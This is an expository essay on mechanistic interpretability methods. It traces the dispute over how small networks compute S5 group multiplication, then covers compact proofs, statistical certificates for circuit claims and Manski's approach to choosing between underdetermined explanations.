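There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards. Doing one rearrangement and then another has the same effect as some single rearrangement, and mathematicians call the 120 rearrangements, combined in this way, the group S₅. The networks in the dispute receive two rearrangements, x and y, and must output xy, the single rearrangement with the same effect as doing y and then x. They have one hidden layer, whose neurons pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero.

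In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed that such networks multiply matrices. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and we can assign a matrix ρ(x) to each shuffle x so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. On their account, the network does the following:

1. It looks up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. It multiplies them to get ρ(xy).
3. It scores each possible answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xyz⁻¹), where z⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes z.

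If z is the right answer, xyz⁻¹ leaves every card in place. With the standard four-by-four matrices for S₅, the trace is the number of cards left in place minus one. The right answer therefore gives a trace of 4, and an answer that is off by one swap gives a trace of 2.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same setup and reached a different conclusion. They claimed that the neurons check which coset the answer belongs to. A coset here is a set such as "all shuffles that move card 1 to place 5". A neuron that checks for this one could use these numbers:

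| Place k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added if y moves card 1 to place k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Added if x moves the card in place k to place 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two numbers cancel exactly when the card that x moves to place 5 is card 1, which means that xy moves card 1 to place 5. If y moves card 1 to place 2 and x moves the card in place 1 to place 5, the sum is 4 − 2 = 2. The neuron becomes active, which rules out every answer that moves card 1 to place 5. If x instead moves the card in place 4 to place 5, the sum is −4 and the neuron stays at zero, although card 1 doesn't end up in place 5 then either. A second neuron with the signs reversed can detect these cases. Checking all 25 combinations of a card and a place is enough to identify the answer.

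Both algorithms are right for all 14,400 pairs of shuffles, so the outputs can't favour either one.

### What the interventions showed

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. More than 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most were almost constant within them. When they deleted the neurons without this property from the S₅ networks, 126 of the 128 kept their accuracy and the other two fell only to 98% and 99%.

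They then altered the S₅ networks in ways for which the coset account made definite predictions:

| Change to the network | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Exchange the numbers stored for x and y | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of the numbers for one shuffle | 0% |
| Reverse the signs for both shuffles | 100% |
| Replace each neuron's function with the absolute value | 100% |

Reversing one sign stops the numbers from cancelling, but reversing both does not. The last change uses the absolute value, which is zero only when the numbers cancel, so a single neuron can do what previously took two. The coset account suggests that this should help, and the networks did give the right answers with even more confidence. Stander and colleagues considered this strong evidence because the matrix account doesn't predict it.

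Stander and colleagues also argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their own account. For example, Chughtai and colleagues had found that the networks' scores were correlated with the traces of the matrices. Stander and colleagues proved that a network that counted the cosets shared by the right answer and a candidate answer would show the same correlation.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on a network where they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. They concluded that these interventions could have given strong evidence against the coset account but gave only weak evidence for it.

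Chughtai and colleagues had left open how the neurons carry out the multiplication, so their matrix account made no clear prediction about the effect of changing the neurons' function to the absolute value. The result therefore couldn't count strongly against their account. The paper on dead salmons recommends checks like Wu and colleagues', which used a network that lacks the proposed mechanism.

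### How the dispute came out

Wu and colleagues found that in every network they examined, each neuron drew on a single set of matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and was constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed. Both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had fully explained how the neurons combine to give an answer.

The coset account requires x's number and y's number to cancel in the right cases, but many lists of numbers would do that. Some of those lists would also bring the sum close to zero in the wrong cases, causing the network to make mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that, in the networks they could explain, the neurons in a circuit all used the same underlying list. In the main S₅ case, there is a neuron for each card and place. It subtracts its activation from the score of every answer that moves that card to that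 place, and adds a quarter of its activation to the score of every other answer.

Suppose the list is 4, 2, 0, −2, −4, and x and y both leave the cards alone. The activations of the 25 neurons add up to 40. The right answer, which also leaves the cards alone, has nothing subtracted, so it scores 40/4 = 10. An answer that swaps cards 1 and 2 moves card 2 to place 1, and the neuron for that card and place has an activation of 2. This answer loses 2 where the right answer gains 0.5, so it scores 10 − 2.5 = 7.5.

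Every wrong answer must lose something in this way. The inputs to the five neurons that match an answer's five moves always add up to zero, because each number on the list appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. All five inputs are zero for the right answer, but a wrong answer makes some of them nonzero, so at least one must be positive.

The same circuit can be described with matrices, which rearrange five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space just as the shuffles rearrange the cards. Wu and colleagues call such a set of points a ρ-set. A single neuron's numbers for one of the two shuffles come from a ρ-set if and only if they have both properties that the earlier teams observed.

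Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this dispute to show why researchers need criteria for choosing between explanations, and they describe the two proposed mechanisms as inconsistent with each other. The algorithms do conflict, but the observations behind them turned out to be compatible. Both accounts were incomplete, so a researcher in 2023 could not have found the full explanation by choosing the simpler one.

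The ρ-set account also explained why networks learn one of S₅'s two sets of four-by-four matrices of this kind much more often than the other. The smallest ρ-set has five points for the common one and ten for the rare one, so a complete circuit needs at least 5² = 25 neurons for the first and 10² = 100 for the second. Across all the sets of matrices for S₅, networks more often learned those with a smaller minimum ρ-set, and ranking the sets by matrix size did not give the same order. This suggests that training favoured one kind of simplicity, but comparing the matrices alone could not have shown which kind.

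### Compact proofs

The interventions had not settled the matter, so Wu and colleagues used a test that Jason Gross and colleagues had introduced in 2024. They turned each explanation into a proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. A program called a verifier takes the network's weights and the explanation, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. This bound has to hold even if the explanation is false, so the verifier can't assume the explanation is true.

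The verifier works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the margin by which the idealised network scores the right answer above every other answer.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could reduce that margin.
4. It counts the pairs of shuffles for which the margin is larger than the limit, since the real network must be right about those.

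In the example above, the right answer leads by at least 2.5. If the real network's scores could reduce this lead by at most 2, the network must give the right answer. If they could reduce it by 3, the verifier can't count that pair, though the network may still be right.

People judge a compact proof by how close its bound is to the true accuracy and by how little computation it takes. Running the network on every input gives a perfect bound but requires no understanding of it. A verifier that always returns 0% is also correct and takes almost no computation, but its bound is uninformative. A good explanation should give a high bound with less computation than checking every input. The ρ-set account saves computation because the idealised network behaves the same way on all pairs of shuffles, so checking one pair establishes the margin for all 14,400.

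Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and compared three verifiers:

| Verifier | Mean accuracy bound | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
| ρ-set account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The mean bound for the ρ-set account is misleading, because the bound was near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that many of these networks didn't fit their explanation. In some, the neurons didn't share one list of numbers, and in others, some of the neurons that the circuit needs were missing. Among the 55 networks without either problem, the mean bound was 91.7%. All 100 networks had the two properties that the earlier teams reported, so testing for those properties could not have distinguished the networks that fit the explanation from those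 that didn't.

A high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low bound is only weak evidence against it. The verifier for the coset account had to use the worst case for everything the account leaves unspecified, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. They also wrote the verifiers for both their own account and the coset account, so someone who favors the coset account might find a proof that gives a higher bound.

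Simplicity has a more modest role here than in Ockham's razor. The length of the proof is proportional to the verifier's running time, so a simple explanation is one that lets the verifier skip work. Skipping work isn't evidence by itself, since the verifier that always returns 0% also does it. But if a verifier skips most of the work and still guarantees high accuracy, the network must have the regularity that made the shortcut possible.

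Compact proofs can't separate every pair of rival explanations. If two explanations lead to the same idealised network and the same shortcuts, they get the same bound. That doesn't matter if they are the same explanation in different notation, but it does if they disagree about something the proof never uses.

Scaling the method to large models is also an open problem. These networks have one hidden layer and only 14,400 possible inputs, and the best explanation still covered only about half of those inputs. Anything an explanation leaves out adds to the worst-case error. In the coset proofs, the idealised networks favoured the right answer, but the possible error was larger than the margin. Most of the computation in a language model is still unexplained, so the possible error would probably be larger than any margin. It is also much harder to define the right answer for every input to a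 language model.

### How many interventions a claim needs

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. The paper is a recent preprint, so other researchers have had little time to check its proofs and experiments.

They define a certificate as a rule for deciding when to assert a claim. The probability that the rule asserts a false claim must be at most α, whatever the true mechanism is and however long the experiment runs. The number of trials needed depends on how hard it is to distinguish the true mechanism from those that would make the claim false.

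To measure this, take one mechanism that would make the claim false. Each trial gives some result, which is more probable under either the true mechanism or the false one. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, averaged over many trials, is the evidence per trial. The information distance D* is the evidence per trial against the false mechanism that is hardest to rule out, using the best available mix of experiments. Any certificate that is sure to assert a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

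ln(1/α) / D*

trials. If α is 0.05 and D* is 0.01, this is ln(20)/0.01, or about 300 interventions. He and colleagues also describe a procedure whose cost approaches this minimum as α gets very small.

Suppose the claim is that swapping the activations of a certain set of components changes the answer as predicted more than 90% of the time, and the true rate is 94%. The false mechanism that is hardest to rule out has a rate of exactly 90%. The evidence per trial is then

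0.94 × ln(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 × ln(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.0102,

so the minimum is about 293 interventions. In one network where the best set of components had this success rate, He and colleagues' certificate typically needed about 1,280. If the true rate were 92%, the minimum would rise to about 1,260, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the cost.

If D* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. This happens when some mechanism that would make the claim false gives every outcome the same probability as the true mechanism does, in every available experiment. He and colleagues give an example with two systems. One has four units that feed into each other in loops, and the other passes signals along a chain in one direction only. At a particular delay, both have exactly the same input-output relationship, so observing inputs and outputs at that delay can't show which system we have.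 Also recording one internal unit would typically give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct system after about 17 trials. Recording all four units would reduce this to about four trials.

### Measuring the smallest circuit

He and colleagues applied this to circuit size, using interchange interventions on sets of components. Circuit size is the number of components in the smallest set whose swaps change the output as predicted at a rate above some threshold.

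They first trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. Each had six hidden units and had to track whether it had seen an odd or even number of 1s. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. With a threshold of 90%, the smallest circuit had two units in 10 of the networks, three units in 19 and four units in one. A researcher who assumed the smallest size, two units, for every network would have been wrong about 20 of them.

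They also measured circuits for the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 small and in five models with the same architecture. These five differed only in their random seed. All six were at least 98.9% accurate.

| Model | Success of best pair of heads | Success of best three heads | Circuit size at 90% | Circuit size at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 21 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
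| Seed 81 | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-2 small | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |

(The last figure for GPT-2 small covers only the 14 heads with the largest individual effects.)

The models that differ only by seed have the same circuit size at the 90% threshold but not at 95%, so a claim like "this model uses two heads" depends on the choice of threshold. In one of these models, the circuit size at 95% also went from two heads to three and back during the second half of training, while the model's accuracy stayed high.

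These circuits have far fewer heads than the 26 that Wang and colleagues assigned to the same task, because He and colleagues looked for sets of heads where changing the activations at the last word is enough to switch the answer. Those sets did not have to include the backup heads or the earlier heads that supply the information, so a circuit of two heads is not a complete explanation of how the model finds the name.

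Larger models have too many sets of heads to test them all, so He and colleagues searched seven language models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters, for promising sets and then tested those sets on new text. Before each test they recorded the claim, such as "at most three heads are enough", and predicted a range for the number of interventions needed to certify it. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. For 89% of the certified claims, the number needed fell within the predicted range.

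He and colleagues chose claims that had already done well in a pilot study, and tested only those they predicted they had the resources to test, so this success rate doesn't mean that almost any claim about a circuit can be certified. But the results are good evidence that the method works on claims like these, particularly since every set of heads they certified also passed a separate check on new text.

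Showing that a small circuit exists takes much less work than showing that no smaller one does. One successful set of components is enough to show that a small circuit exists, but an experimenter who claims it is the smallest has to rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all the single heads in a model took roughly 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all the pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000. So when someone reports "the smallest circuit", it is worth checking whether they ruled out the smaller sets.

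Circuits can also look smaller than they are when a search finds a set that passes by luck. He and colleagues simulated this for sets whose true success rate was at least half a percentage point below the threshold. With 100 prompts, the usual method wrongly passed at least one set in 38% of simulations. With 2,000 prompts, it still did so in 16%.

All these studies measure the size of the smallest circuit rather than treating small size as a reason to believe an explanation. Three related models recall the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. He et al. certified that the model with 1.5 billion parameters needs exactly two heads, while those with 0.5 and 3 billion need exactly three. A researcher could not have predicted this from the models' behaviour or size, and a general preference for fewer heads would have given the wrong answer for two of the three.

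### What to do when no available test decides

Sometimes the right experiment is impossible or too expensive, and several explanations remain. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) argues that researchers shouldn't then use Occam's razor to pick one. He objects that "simplicity" is vague and says he knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. He adds that advocates of the razor haven't explained why choosing a theory this way should lead to good decisions. Milton Friedman, for example, told economists to choose one hypothesis even though the choice must be partly arbitrary, but he didn't say why they had to choose only one.

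The penalty on flexibility partly answers Manski's second objection, but it doesn't help when the surviving explanations fit all the evidence equally well, which is the situation that concerns him.

Manski recommends keeping every credible theory that the evidence allows and reporting the range of answers they give. Climate science is one of his examples. Several dozen groups run their own climate models, and they have no agreed way to identify the best one. Many researchers combine the models into a single forecast. He and two colleagues proposed instead that scientists forecast with several credible models, and that governments choose policies knowing that any of these models may be right.

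An interpretability researcher could do the same. If thousands of explanations survive, as in the XOR network, a full list would be useless, but she could report the range of answers they give to a practical question, such as how often the model will fail if someone removes head A. She could then show how much assuming a simple mechanism narrows that range. Manski warns that stronger assumptions give stronger but less credible conclusions. Reporting both ranges would let readers see how much the answer depends on that assumption.

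People often have to act before anyone knows which explanation is true. Suppose an engineer wants to stop a model from answering "Mary", and two explanations still fit the evidence. Either head A produces the answer alone, or heads A and B can each produce it. Stopping the answer is worth 10 points, and removing each head subtracts 1 point because it slightly damages the model.

| Action | Value if only A produces the answer | Value if A and B each can | Largest regret |
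|---|---|---|---|
| Remove nothing | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Remove A | 9 | −1 | 9 |
| Remove A and B | 8 | 8 | 1 |

An action's regret under an explanation is how much worse it does than the best action under that explanation. Manski discusses two rules for people who can't assign credible probabilities to the explanations. The maximin rule chooses the action with the best worst-case value, and the minimax-regret rule chooses the action with the smallest worst-case regret. Here both rules lead to removing both heads. Someone who accepted the simpler explanation would remove only A and might achieve nothing.

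An engineer who has credible probabilities can instead choose the action with the highest expected value. Removing just A is then better only if she is more than 90% confident that A works alone. The three-gate XOR algorithm had a probability of 89% under a simplicity prior, and even that would be slightly too low.

Maximin and minimax regret can lead to different choices. If removing B subtracted 6 points instead of 1, removing both heads would be worth 3 points under either explanation. She would still remove both under maximin, because removing nothing could leave her with 0 and removing only A could leave her with −1. But the largest regrets would now be 9 for removing nothing, 4 for removing only A and 6 for removing both, so she would remove only A under minimax regret. Someone who accepted the simpler explanation would make the same choice, but here the reason is the 6 points lost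 by removing B.

Both rules depend on which explanations the engineer considers. If she includes every far-fetched possibility, the worst of them may determine what she does. Neither rule protects her if she leaves out the true explanation. Manski accepts that people have to judge which theories are credible, and that his approach doesn't deal with possibilities nobody has thought of. For a network, the best grounds for judging credibility are usually facts about its training and the results of earlier experiments. If the engineer excludes the explanation that involves two heads only because it is more complicated, she is using Occam's razor.
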